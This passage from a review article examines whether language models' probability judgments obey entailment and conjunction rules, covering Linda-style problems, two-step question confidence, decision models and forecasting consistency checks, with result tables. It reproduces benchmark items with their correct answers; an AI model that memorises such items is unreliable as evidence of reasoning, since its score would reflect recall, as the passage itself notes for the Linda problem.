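Weighting the tokens makes exact ties very rare, and it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 76% on narrower versions and from 74% to 83% on broader ones. Freedman and Toni say the method improved only GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini also did better than with a number alone, by about nine and five points. Gains of this size would be expected if many of the earlier failures were ties. GPT-4o's remaining failures, 24% and 17%, must be almost entirely reversals, though some may be by a fraction of a point. These are probably the study's best estimates of a violation rate. With 100 pairs, the 76% has a margin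 of error of about eight points.

Freedman and Toni also found that the two GPT models failed less often than Gemma but by larger amounts. On the broader versions, the GPT models' average error was larger than Gemma's with every method. Ties may explain some of this. A tie counts as a failure of size zero, so a model that gives most claims the same few numbers will fail often but by small amounts.

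### Why broader versions gave better results

The gap between 58% and 72% is odd because both figures come from the same logical test. Every pair has a narrower and a broader claim, and the original is the broader one in half of the pairs and the narrower one in the rest. Yet scores were better for the broader versions in all 23 combinations of model and method.

GPT-4o may have taken larger steps when it broadened claims than when it narrowed them. Random error is less likely to reverse a larger difference in probability. If random error were the only cause of failure, accuracies of 58% for narrowing and 72% for broadening would mean that the typical broadening changed the probability about three times as much as the typical narrowing. That is quite possible, since GPT-4o wrote both sets and nobody required it to make the steps equal.

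The plausibility hypothesis could also explain the gap, but only if GPT-4o used different kinds of change to narrow and broaden claims. Extra detail can make a narrower version more convincing than the original, but the original also has more detail than its broader version, so the same effect should cause violations in those pairs too. GPT-4o might, for example, have narrowed claims by adding a fact and broadened them by loosening a term, such as changing "slightly higher" to "at least as high". Loosening a term mostly makes a claim sound safer, which raises its probability as the rule requires, whereas adding a fact can raise the probability of a claim that the rule says should be no more probable than the original.

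Comparing each narrowest claim directly with its broadest would show how accuracy changes over a larger step, but Freedman and Toni's tables don't include this comparison. Sorting the pairs by the kind of change would be even more useful. Without either analysis, the gap fits both explanations, and the headline accuracy of 58% reflects how far GPT-4o narrowed the claims as much as how well the models judged them.

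### Newer models on combined claims

All seven models are now old. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five newer ones on 50 items that compare "A and B" with "A" alone. Google's Gemini Flash 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, broke the rule in 5% of checks, and Mistral Large broke it in 10%.

This is a large improvement on the 2024 figures, but better models may not explain all of it. Cho and Koshiyama allow ties, and their prompt asks for a sentence or two of reasoning with each probability. Their combined claims may also narrow the original claims more than GPT-4o's versions did. The sample is also small. Every rate in English is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons, so Haiku's 5% would be a single reversal. A model with no errors in 20 comparisons could still have a true violation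 rate of up to 14%.

When the items were translated, the average rate across ten languages was 0.5% for Sonnet, 2% for Gemini and 8.5% for Haiku. Because the translations are versions of the same items, they provide more evidence about the effect of language than about other kinds of claim.

The same models were less consistent in other ways. When Cho and Koshiyama asked separately for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would fail, Opus's two answers added up to about 95% on average, and Mistral Large's to about 112%. The researchers also gave the models evidence for or against an outcome in steps of increasing strength, and all five moved the probability the wrong way in roughly 30% of comparisons. This second result doesn't involve entailment, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of which evidence is stronger. But it suggests that a model can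 learn that "A and B" must get a lower number than "A" without consistently estimating how likely A is.

### Questions with two steps

Matta and colleagues looked for violations in a model's confidence in its own answers. They used two-step questions such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The first president was Sam Nujoma, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. The researchers compared the model's confidence in its answer to the whole question with its confidence when it was told the answer to the first step, Nujoma, and asked only the second, "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They argue that anyone who gets the whole question right also gets the second step right, so confidence in the whole must not exceed confidence in the second step.

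The questions come from *MuSiQue*, a dataset that Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built to test reasoning. They joined two questions from existing collections when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. To stop models from skipping the first step, they hid that name in the second question and discarded the pair if a question-answering system could still answer the second question.

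In the main experiment, Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-30B answered each question 16 times. Measured by sampling frequency, its confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step in 31.0% of cases. The researchers also measured verbalized confidence by asking the model after each reply for the probability that the reply was correct, then taking the highest of the 16 numbers. By that measure, the rate was 4.9%.

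### How scores near 1 hide failures

Matta and colleagues found that almost all the verbalized scores were at the extremes of the scale, mostly close to 1, which they call saturation. If both questions in a pair get a score of 1.00, they tie and the pair passes, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model is more coherent when it states its confidence in words.

Suppose a model ignores the question, writes 1.00 in 95% of cases and picks a random lower number in the rest. It will violate the rule in 4.9% of pairs, because a violation requires a score below 1.00 on the second step. The exact match with the observed rate is a coincidence, but the example shows that a rate this low needn't reflect any connection between the two scores. Taking the highest of 16 numbers makes saturation worse. If each reply independently had a one-in-five chance of getting 1.00, the highest score would be 1.00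 for 97% of questions.

On a separate set of 1,500 short factual questions, the model gave different answers on different attempts and rated each one nearly certain. Its scores for rival answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but missed that total by 5.1 on average. Most of those answers were also wrong. The verbalized scores had a calibration error of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for sampling frequency. So a low violation rate means little unless the scores also vary from question to question.

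Sampling frequency avoids saturation, but with only 16 replies to each question, chance alone can reverse the order of two close probabilities. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not sampling noise, because inconsistency between paraphrases of a question grew when they used 16 replies instead of four. They do not report the same check for two-step questions, so noise could account for a good part of the 31%.

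### Model size, written reasoning and human feedback

Matta and colleagues repeated their tests on other models with fewer questions, and reported violation rates for five of those models. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Model | Violations by sampling frequency | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.3% | 2 of 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 14 of 35 |
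| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 11 of 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% | 9 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.7% | 9 of 38 |

The smallest model has the lowest rate, but with only two reversals in 14 pairs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to over 40%. According to a caption in the paper, structural consistency improves with model size. These five rates show no such trend, but there are too few pairs to rule one out. The researchers began with 200 questions per task and probably lost many because they excluded refusals and replies that ran out of space.

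The results on written reasoning and human feedback concern a different rule, the product rule, which here requires confidence in the whole question to equal confidence in the right first answer times confidence in the second step. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced the average deviation from this rule from 0.244 to 0.144. If the rule held exactly, confidence in the whole could never exceed confidence in the second step, because confidence in the first answer is at most 1. The smaller deviation is therefore mildly encouraging, but confidence in the whole could still have exceeded confidence in the second step just as often as before, or more often.

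Training from human feedback adjusts a model towards replies that people rate highly. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia had trained further in this way. Nemotron's departure from the product rule was 15% larger, and its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, their calibration and discrimination scores for the original model are identical to those they report for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. If they used that model, it had already been trained on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

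### A coherent agent can fail the two-step test

The 31% figure also depends on the claim that a right answer to the whole question guarantees a right answer to the second step. Matta and colleagues say this holds "by construction of the dataset". It does hold for the dataset's own answers. For example, Pohamba is the correct answer to both questions about Namibia. But the test uses the model's confidence in its own answers, which may differ from the dataset's.

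Imagine an agent who wrongly thinks that Pohamba was probably Namibia's first president. She knows that Hage Geingob succeeded Pohamba, and she knows little about Nujoma. Her credences come from a single probability distribution:

| First president | Successor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pohamba | Geingob | 76% |
| Pohamba | Someone else | 4% |
| Nujoma | Pohamba | 10% |
| Nujoma | Geingob | 6% |
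| Nujoma | Someone else | 4% |

When asked who succeeded the first president, she answers "Geingob" with a confidence of 76% + 6% = 82%. She then learns that the first president was Nujoma. Only the last three rows remain possible, with a combined probability of 20%. Her best answer is now "Pohamba", at 10% / 20% = 50%. Her confidence has fallen by 32 points, which the test counts as a violation. But her probabilities are coherent, so no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her. Her confidence fell because it was based on a false belief about who the first president was, and she gave up that belief when she learned the correct answer.

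The inclusion fails because her two answers differ. "Geingob" could be the right answer to the whole question even if "Pohamba" is the wrong answer to the second step. If anything, Trivedi and colleagues' filter makes such cases more likely. They chose questions whose second step depends heavily on the first answer, so an agent with the wrong name in mind will usually reach a different answer.

An agent's confidence can fall even if her final answer is right throughout. Another question in the dataset asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, so the answer is the pound. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that he died in London and a 20% chance that he died in Belfast. She is certain that London uses the pound but only 80% sure that Belfast does. Her confidence in "the pound" is 80% + 20% × 80% = 96%, and it properly drops to 80% when she learns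 that he died in Belfast.

There is a limit to how far a coherent agent's confidence can fall. Let a be her credence in the right first answer, and m her confidence in her best answer to the second step once she has been given it. For any final answer y:

P(y) = a × P(y | right first answer) + (1 − a) × P(y | another first answer)

P(y) ≤ a × m + (1 − a) = m + (1 − a)(1 − m)

So her confidence in the whole question can exceed m by at most (1 − a)(1 − m). In the Namibia example, a is 0.20 and m is 0.50, so her confidence can fall by up to 40 points. If she is already 90% sure of Nujoma and m is 0.50, it can fall by at most five points. If she is certain of Nujoma, it cannot fall at all, and Matta and colleagues' inequality follows exactly.

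Their test would therefore be sound for questions where the model is already nearly certain of the right first answer. For other questions, they could count a violation only when the fall exceeds the limit. They already have the numbers for this, because the product rule uses the model's confidence in the right first answer. A simpler test would compare two fixed claims. "Nujoma was the first president and Pohamba succeeded him" entails "Pohamba succeeded Nujoma", so no coherent agent can give the first claim a higher probability than the second, even if the agent is wrong about Namibia.

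It is unclear how many of the 31% are proper losses of confidence. The share may be large, because the model's poor record on short factual questions suggests that its first answer was often wrong. The paper also describes the pairs in two ways, as the whole question and its second step in the main text, but as the whole question and its first step in an appendix. Even a right final answer can follow a wrong first step, as in the example of the agent who believes that Giles died in London.

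A complete test of two-step questions has to cover every first answer the model considers possible. By the law of total probability, the model's confidence in a final answer should equal the average of its confidence given each possible first answer, weighted by the probability of that first answer. The agent in the Namibia example obeys this law. She gives Pohamba an 80% chance of being first and Nujoma 20%, and she is 95% confident of "Geingob" if it was Pohamba and 30% if it was Nujoma, so her overall confidence in "Geingob" is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 82%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven leading models against this law in cases where they have to infer the unknown quantity from context. The least coherent model scored about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent. The persistent errors were specific to particular items, were unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, and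 tended to accompany wrong answers. These errors violate probability theory, while Matta and colleagues' reversals may not.

### A decision model and three exclusive labels

Entailment is easier to guarantee when the possible answers form a short, closed list. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, the label indicates whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In the other 60, it indicates whether passages from a medical study support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. Every question includes the label definitions and an instruction that exactly one label applies.

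"The label is neutral" then entails both "the label is not contradiction" and "the label is either entailment or neutral". Each item provides 12 such pairs, for a total of 1,920, and nobody has to judge whether the entailments hold.

Li and colleagues wanted to test Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers yes/no or multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Automated systems act directly on the probabilities from such models, for example by passing a case to a person when the probability is too low. For comparison, they used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off, and took its credences from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

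| Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shortfall | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Pairs reversed by more than five points | 8.4% | 14.5% |

Noise explains little of Jev's rate, since its answers to a repeated question differed by only 1.2 points on average. Qwen's figure is less certain because "yes" and "no" together had less than 80% of the token probability for 30% of its "either/or" questions, so dividing by their sum may have distorted the result.

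Both models passed most of the checks, but many of the checks are easy. The broader claim covers exactly one more label than the narrower one. If that label is reasonably likely to apply, the two probabilities are far apart, and only a large error can reverse their order. The checks are hard when the extra label is very unlikely to apply.

One item pairs a premise about introducing routine screening for substance abuse in emergency departments with the hypothesis that routine screening has no effect on prevention. Of the 100 people who labelled it, 60 chose "contradiction", 37 chose "neutral" and 3 chose "entailment". Someone who used these shares as credences would give 37% to "neutral" and 40% to "either entailment or neutral".

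Small systematic errors are enough to reverse the order of such a pair. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, a coherent model's answers must average one third for single labels and two thirds for "either/or" claims. Jev's answers were on average 4.7 points too high for single labels and 4.3 points too low for "either/or" claims. On the screening item, errors of this size would turn 37% and 40% into about 42% and 36%, putting the single label six points above the "either/or" claim. Qwen's answers were too low for both kinds of claim, but by 14 points more for "either/or" claims, so it was at even greater risk of reversing the order.

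The wording of the broader claim also affects its probability. "Not contradiction" and "either entailment or neutral" describe the same situations, but Jev's probabilities for such pairs differed by six points on average and Qwen's by almost 11. Both models tended to give the "either/or" wording the lower probability. A model that added up the weights of possible situations would give both wordings the same probability. The models' probabilities therefore depend partly on the form of the sentence, as the plausibility hypothesis predicts, although "either entailment or neutral" is no less convincing a story than "not contradiction".

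## Conjunction problems about described people

Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda problem to test what happens when an added detail makes a claim more convincing. The tests described above could not show this because labels such as "neutral" don't tell a story. The Linda problem has become the most famous test of the monotonicity rule, and many experiments on language models copy its form.

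### The Linda problem

People read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then rank eight statements about her from most to least probable. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the others, such as that she sells insurance, are there only to distract from the comparison between these two.

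Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the statement that a person is a feminist bank teller cannot be more probable than the statement that she is a bank teller. Most people still rank the first statement higher. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024) cites an accuracy of 15% among students, including some who had studied statistics, when they saw the full list of statements. Accuracy rose to 64% when students saw only these two.

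Tversky and Kahneman attribute the conjunction fallacy to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how closely it matches a typical example. Linda is much more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) mentions two rival explanations: people may misread "and", or they may average the probabilities of the two parts.

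These explanations predict errors in different cases. A club that welcomes "beginners and experts" admits anyone who is either. Someone who reads "bank teller and feminist" the same way, as "bank teller or feminist", will find it at least as probable as "bank teller" alone, whatever the added detail is. Someone who averages 5% for "bank teller" and 80% for "feminist" gets 42.5%, and so rates the longer statement above "bank teller" alone. Averaging produces this error whenever the added detail is more probable than the job, even if the detail is unrelated to the description, such as owning an umbrella. Under representativeness, the error occurs only when the detail fits the description.

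Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, note that people still make the conjunction error when problems are reworded in ways meant to prevent misunderstanding, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also describe the Bayesian sampler, an account in which people judge probabilities from small samples drawn from memory.

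For a language model, the representativeness explanation is nearly the same as the plausibility hypothesis. The Linda problem tests that hypothesis more clearly than a chain of thresholds can, because adding that Linda is a feminist makes the statement about her less probable but more plausible. Replacing that detail with an irrelevant one provides a control, since a model that judges by plausibility should then choose correctly.

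### Fitting and irrelevant details

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with nine models and 400 pairs of problems. Its example describes Kai, a community leader who is passionate about preserving his Pacific Islander heritage. The shorter option is that he works in law enforcement, and the longer one adds either that he takes part in cultural preservation organizations or that he learns the ukulele.

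The 400 pairs consist of 300 short stories and 100 medical cases. In one story, Michelle is extremely hungry and finds nothing in the refrigerator. The model chooses between her buying food and her buying food for a stated reason. GPT-4 wrote one reason that fit the story and one that didn't.

The table gives the results for six of the models when they answered without examples or instructions to reason.

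| Model | Wrong only with the fitting detail | Wrong only with the irrelevant detail | Same result with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 160 | 4 | 236 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 | 142 |
| Llama 3 70B | 321 | 10 | 69 |
| Mistral Large | 388 | 8 | 4 |

GPT-4o was therefore wrong on at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail and right on at least 90% of those with an irrelevant one. The plausibility hypothesis predicts almost exactly this pattern. Misreading "and" as "or" would not explain it, because GPT-4o would then favour the longer option with either kind of detail.

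A different misunderstanding might instead explain this pattern. After a story, a model could take "Which is more likely?" as a request for the better ending. Adding a sensible reason improves an ending, while adding an irrelevant one makes it worse. A model that read the question this way would produce the same pattern without misjudging any probability.

The prompt made a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, there were still 281 pairs in which it failed only when the added detail fit the description. With three solved examples instead, that number fell to one, and the model's accuracy was close to 100%. But the right answer to these problems is always the shorter option, so a model could learn from the examples to pick that without considering probability. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised the number to 72, perhaps because writing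 out the reasoning made the model focus on the details again.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet genuine reasoners. Their test clearly shows that most of the models make mistakes that depend on a problem's content, but such a model might still know the rule and apply it only some of the time.

### Changing the name

The same researchers suspected that models had learned to associate the name Linda with the right answer. Before each of 500 problems, they gave each model one solved example, either the Linda problem or a new problem about a man called Bob. Llama 3 70B solved 253 problems only after the Linda example and 18 only after the Bob example. For GPT-4o the numbers were 14 and 18, which is no real difference, but they were 64 and 22 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

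Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name, but they changed much more than the name. Bob is a keen environmentalist. In one option he works for a renewable energy company, and in the other he also belongs to an environmental group. The job fits the description as well as the added detail does, and the longer option comes first. Either change could make Bob a less helpful example than Linda.

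Another of their experiments changed only the name, replacing a celebrity with an unknown person in 100 problems. In one problem, either Taylor Swift or "Lauren" goes on tour, and the model chooses whether it is more likely that the first show flops or that the first show flops and the tour then sells over a million tickets. GPT-4o answered correctly for only the unknown person in 19 pairs and for only the celebrity in three. Much like Linda's description, a famous name makes the added detail about ticket sales easy to believe. The effect was statistically significant in only 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt, mostly those without solved examples.

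### Replacing words with meaningless labels

Chadimová and colleagues tried removing the suggestive words altogether. Their problem describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café. The model has to choose whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 70B each answered 20 times, and none of the 80 replies was correct. The models chose the longer option in 61 replies, and Gemini declined to choose in the other 19.

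This failure is less serious than it looks because a woman reading in a café almost certainly likes to read, so the two options have nearly the same probability. A coherent model could round both probabilities to the same number and, if it had to choose, pick either option.

The researchers then replaced "artist" with "b321", "likes to read" with "4l5i", and so on. This produced 14 correct replies out of 40, or 13 out of 40 if the prompt also contained neutral descriptions such as "type of occupation". But most of the improvement came from a different model in each version, which makes it hard to draw a general lesson. Gemini was right in all ten runs without the descriptions and in none with them, whereas GPT-4 was right in one run without them and in all ten with them.

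Both prompts also contained a note that the hobby 4l5i was possibly linked to what the person was doing, which partly reveals that the detail fits. A further experiment tested this note separately. It presented the description as a table and used five models, most of them newer.

| Version of the table | Correct replies out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 11 |
| Labels without the note | 32 |
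| Labels with the note | 14 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt hinted that the detail fitted, even though the words were meaningless. This is better evidence for the plausibility hypothesis than the original comparison, although each model's ten runs repeated a single prompt and so are not separate tests.

Gemini was wrong every time in all three versions. In one explanation, it wrote that 4l5i suggested a more specific detail and was therefore more likely, which reverses the monotonicity rule. Chadimová and colleagues accept that hiding suggestive words cannot correct this kind of misunderstanding.

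### Famous problems and unfamiliar ones

Textbooks and articles have repeated the Linda problem for four decades, usually with the answer. A model trained on them may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. In April 2024, Peruchini and Teixeira checked for this by inventing Mary, a 22-year-old natural sciences student who is a vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs. The two options were that Mary is a waitress and that she is a waitress who is active in the environmental cause.

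Each chatbot answered the two-option version of each problem 68 times. ChatGPT-3.5 answered the Linda problem correctly 98.5% of the time and the Mary problem 42.6% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 92.6% and 58.8%. The chatbots often mentioned the original experiment when answering about Linda.

Gemini's result is not as bad as it seems. Peruchini and Teixeira classed 32.4% of its replies about Mary as inconclusive, a category that includes replies calling the two options equally probable, which the rule allows. Only about 9% of Gemini's replies clearly favored the wrong option.

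A correct answer about Linda is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow the rule elsewhere. The model might be reproducing a memorized answer, or the familiar text might prompt it to apply the rule correctly. In either case, its success would depend on the problem being familiar.

Jev, the decision model that Li and colleagues tested with exclusive labels, showed the most extreme contrast between the original problem and an edited version. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it each version 500 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version.

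The original and edited versions both compare the claim that a person has a certain occupation with the claim that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. The paper describes the edit only in general terms and does not print the new wording, so readers can't tell whether the new detail fitted the description better or whether the new text was ambiguous.

Jev outputs a probability that each option is the right choice. For the correct option, this probability averaged 94% or 87% on the original, depending on the order, and under 3% on the edited version. Jev's choice of the longer claim breaks the monotonicity rule, but these probabilities don't, because they are not credences in the two claims about the person.

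Jev's answer to one edited problem was stable across 500 runs, but a single problem can't show that Jev usually fails on unfamiliar ones. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more problems, varying the subject, the language, the quality of the grammar and the plausibility of the added event. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. It failed every time on nine problems and never on eleven.

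Jev's accuracy also depended on the order of the options. It was right 40% of the time when the longer option came first and 52% when it came second, and on two problems changing the order took it from always wrong to always right. Plausibility cannot explain this, since the claims were the same in both orders. Imperatrice and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for plausible and implausible additions, a comparison that would have tested the hypothesis directly.

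They also avoid concluding that Jev memorized the Linda problem. Jev answered adapted versions of three other well-known trick questions correctly in every run, so changing a famous puzzle doesn't always make it answer wrongly.

### Models that reason before answering

Jev answers without written reasoning, and so did most of the models in the café experiments. Chadimová and colleagues also gave the original café problem to two models that reason before they reply. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right in all ten runs and OpenAI's o3-mini in six. When the description was presented as a table, Gemini was still right in all ten runs, but o3-mini was right in only three.

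Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, on a much larger scale. They used claims about the 2020 American presidential election, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. In each of 553 sessions, GPT-5 answered as someone with the same age, sex, education and home state as a person who had answered the questions before the election. The researchers asked GPT-5 for first impressions, as the human participants had been asked for theirs.

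GPT-5 gave a combined claim a higher probability than at least one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. GPT-5's rate is much lower, but still high for a rule with no exceptions. Noise may account for some of these cases. A candidate's wins in different states tend to go together, so the probability of two wins can be very close to the probability of the less likely one, and a small random error in either estimate could put them in the wrong order. On the other hand, each prompt included the seven most recent questions and answers, which could have helped GPT-5 stay consistent.

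In 99.5% of GPT-5's errors, it rated the combined claim more probable than one part but not the other. Averaging the two parts' probabilities would produce this pattern, because an average lies between the two numbers. But a language model that always averaged would make an error almost every time the parts had different probabilities. Imannezhad and colleagues prefer a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which a combined claim also cannot be rated more probable than both parts. They acknowledge that the pattern may just reflect how few errors GPT-5 made.

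These election claims don't come with a description that an added detail could match, so they are less likely than the Linda problem to lead GPT-5 to rate a specific claim as more probable than the general one. The same is true of the combined claims on which the newer models tested by Cho and Koshiyama did so well.

### The rule as a question of logic

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models directly which conclusions follow from statements containing words such as "probably". One question, which is close to the monotonicity rule, is whether Savir will probably be at the party if Savir and Ashwin will probably both be there. The answer is yes, because the probability that Savir attends must be at least as high as the probability that both do.

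The reverse inference is invalid. Even if Savir will probably come and Ashwin will probably come, it doesn't follow that both will probably come. If each has a 60% chance of coming and neither affects the other, the chance that both come is 36%. The researchers also tried a version in which one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation there.

The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly. The first column gives separate figures for questions about the first and second person named, and the second column gives separate figures for the versions with two people and with two activities.

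| Model | Accepts "probably both, so probably one" | Rejects "probably each, so probably both" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% / 95% | 99% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 100% | 96% / 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% / 66% | 95% / 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% / 98% | 100% / 4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Mean of all 29 | 85% / 89% | 52% / 39% |

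Most models accept the valid inference, but this doesn't by itself show that they know the rule, because some of them would accept almost any inference. Qwen3 0.6B answers yes to both valid and invalid inferences, so its 100% score on the valid one is not evidence that it grasps the logic. Hasan and colleagues split the questions across all thirteen kinds of inference in the benchmark by whether the right answer was yes or no. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on the group where they scored lower. The researchers turned written reasoning off or down wherever they could, so these results are for quick answers.

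A model can accept the invalid inference without violating the monotonicity rule. For example, it could coherently give 60% to each person's attendance and 55% to both coming. Accepting the inference does suggest that the model gives combined claims too high a probability, which is the same direction of error as in the Linda problem.

A model can endorse the conjunction rule and still break it. In one of Peruchini and Teixeira's transcripts, Gemini called the feminist bank teller the more probable option, identified the question as a classic example of the conjunction fallacy, and then explained that the more specific option was less likely. GPT-5.4-mini may have the opposite problem, since it often rejected the valid inference but might still give a pair of events a probability no higher than that of either event.

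Recognizing when the rule applies seems to be part of the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues found that models did better when the prompt identified the question as a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy. Someone who asks for a forecast is unlikely to include such a hint.

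## Forecasting questions asked one at a time

A model could answer the Linda problem from memory because textbooks print the answer, but it can't do that for a question about next year. Forecasting questions also form natural nested chains when they differ only in their deadlines or numerical thresholds. Forecasting websites attach written criteria to each question, which leave less room for misreading than a sentence about a bank teller. After the events, researchers can check whether the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

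### Sports records that get slower

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to find mistakes in systems whose answers nobody can check directly. They point out that a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the team's real chances are.

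In their own test of ordering, they asked for quantities instead of probabilities. They prepared 50 questions and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to answer each one for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some questions were about sports records, such as the men's 100 metres, and others were about running totals, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest. A sprint record can only get faster and a running total can only grow, so the five answers must move in one direction.

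This is the monotonicity rule in another form, at least if each answer is the model's median forecast. Suppose a model predicts that the 100-metre record will be 9.50 seconds in 2028. That forecast implies a 50% chance of a record of 9.50 or faster by 2028. The record can't get slower, so the chance for 2032 must be at least 50%, but a forecast of 9.55 for 2032 implies that the chance is below 50%.

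Fluri and his co-authors scored each set of five answers by its rank correlation with the correct order, ρ:

violation = (1 − ρ) / 2

The score is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a complete reversal, and anything above 0.2 counted as a strong violation. This threshold is lenient, since swapping two neighbouring answers scores 0.05 and even swapping the first and third scores only 0.20. The score also slightly penalises some answers that break no rule. For example, forecasting that a record will stay level for four dates and then improve scores 0.15.

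GPT-3.5 Turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. When sampling was more random and the median was taken over six answers instead of three, the rates were 26% and 12%. Randomness probably doesn't explain all the violations. When Fluri and colleagues plotted six repeated answers for a sample of questions, some of GPT-4's forecasts were out of order even after allowing for the whole spread of answers. Both models are now long out of date, but the method is still in use.

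### Building the question pairs

Paleka and colleagues applied the method to probabilities on a much larger scale. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, with outcomes known by mid-August 2024. They also had language models write questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. Articles usually report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions would be "yes". To balance this, GPT-4o wrote variants with a different company or country. For example, it turned a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. The researchers used 1,000 of the news questions. All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the outcomes.

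For the entailment check, GPT-4o took a question and wrote a broader one whose answer must be "yes" whenever the original's is. In one valid pair, the original question defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people, and the broader one defines it as more than 10. The same model checked the pairs, so some faulty ones probably remain.

Other checks combine two questions. Random combinations would be strange, like the researchers' example of SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. So the researchers had a language model score 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the highest-scoring ones.

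Each check used 200 sets of questions from the forecasting websites and 300 from the news. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most answered both with and without instructions to reason first. Each query contained one question. A violation again meant a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 in the logarithmic market, which corresponds to a reversal of about ten percentage points in the middle of the scale.

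### How o1-mini did on the ten checks

The table shows what each check requires and how often o1-mini failed it.

| Check | Requirement | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 53% |
| Entailment | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A entails B | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
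| Disjunction | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% |
| Conjunction with disjunction | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| Separate parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

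On the entailment check, o1-mini failed about 54 of the 200 website pairs (27%) and 54 of the 300 news pairs (18%). The test based on 400 simulated worlds gives almost the same rates, 29% and 19%. The gap between the two sources is larger than chance would usually produce. GPT-4o may have broadened the news questions more, which would make o1-mini less likely to put the two probabilities in the wrong order.

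These rates are high for a test that doesn't count small reversals, but o1-mini wasn't typical. GPT-4o mini failed 10% of the entailment pairs from the news. GPT-4o, instructed to reason first, failed 7% of another 300 pairs about events up to 2028. Its true failure rate may be higher, because GPT-4o also wrote the questions. Fluri and colleagues argue that a test underestimates a model's error rate if the model helped to write it.

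### Why an inequality is easier than an equality

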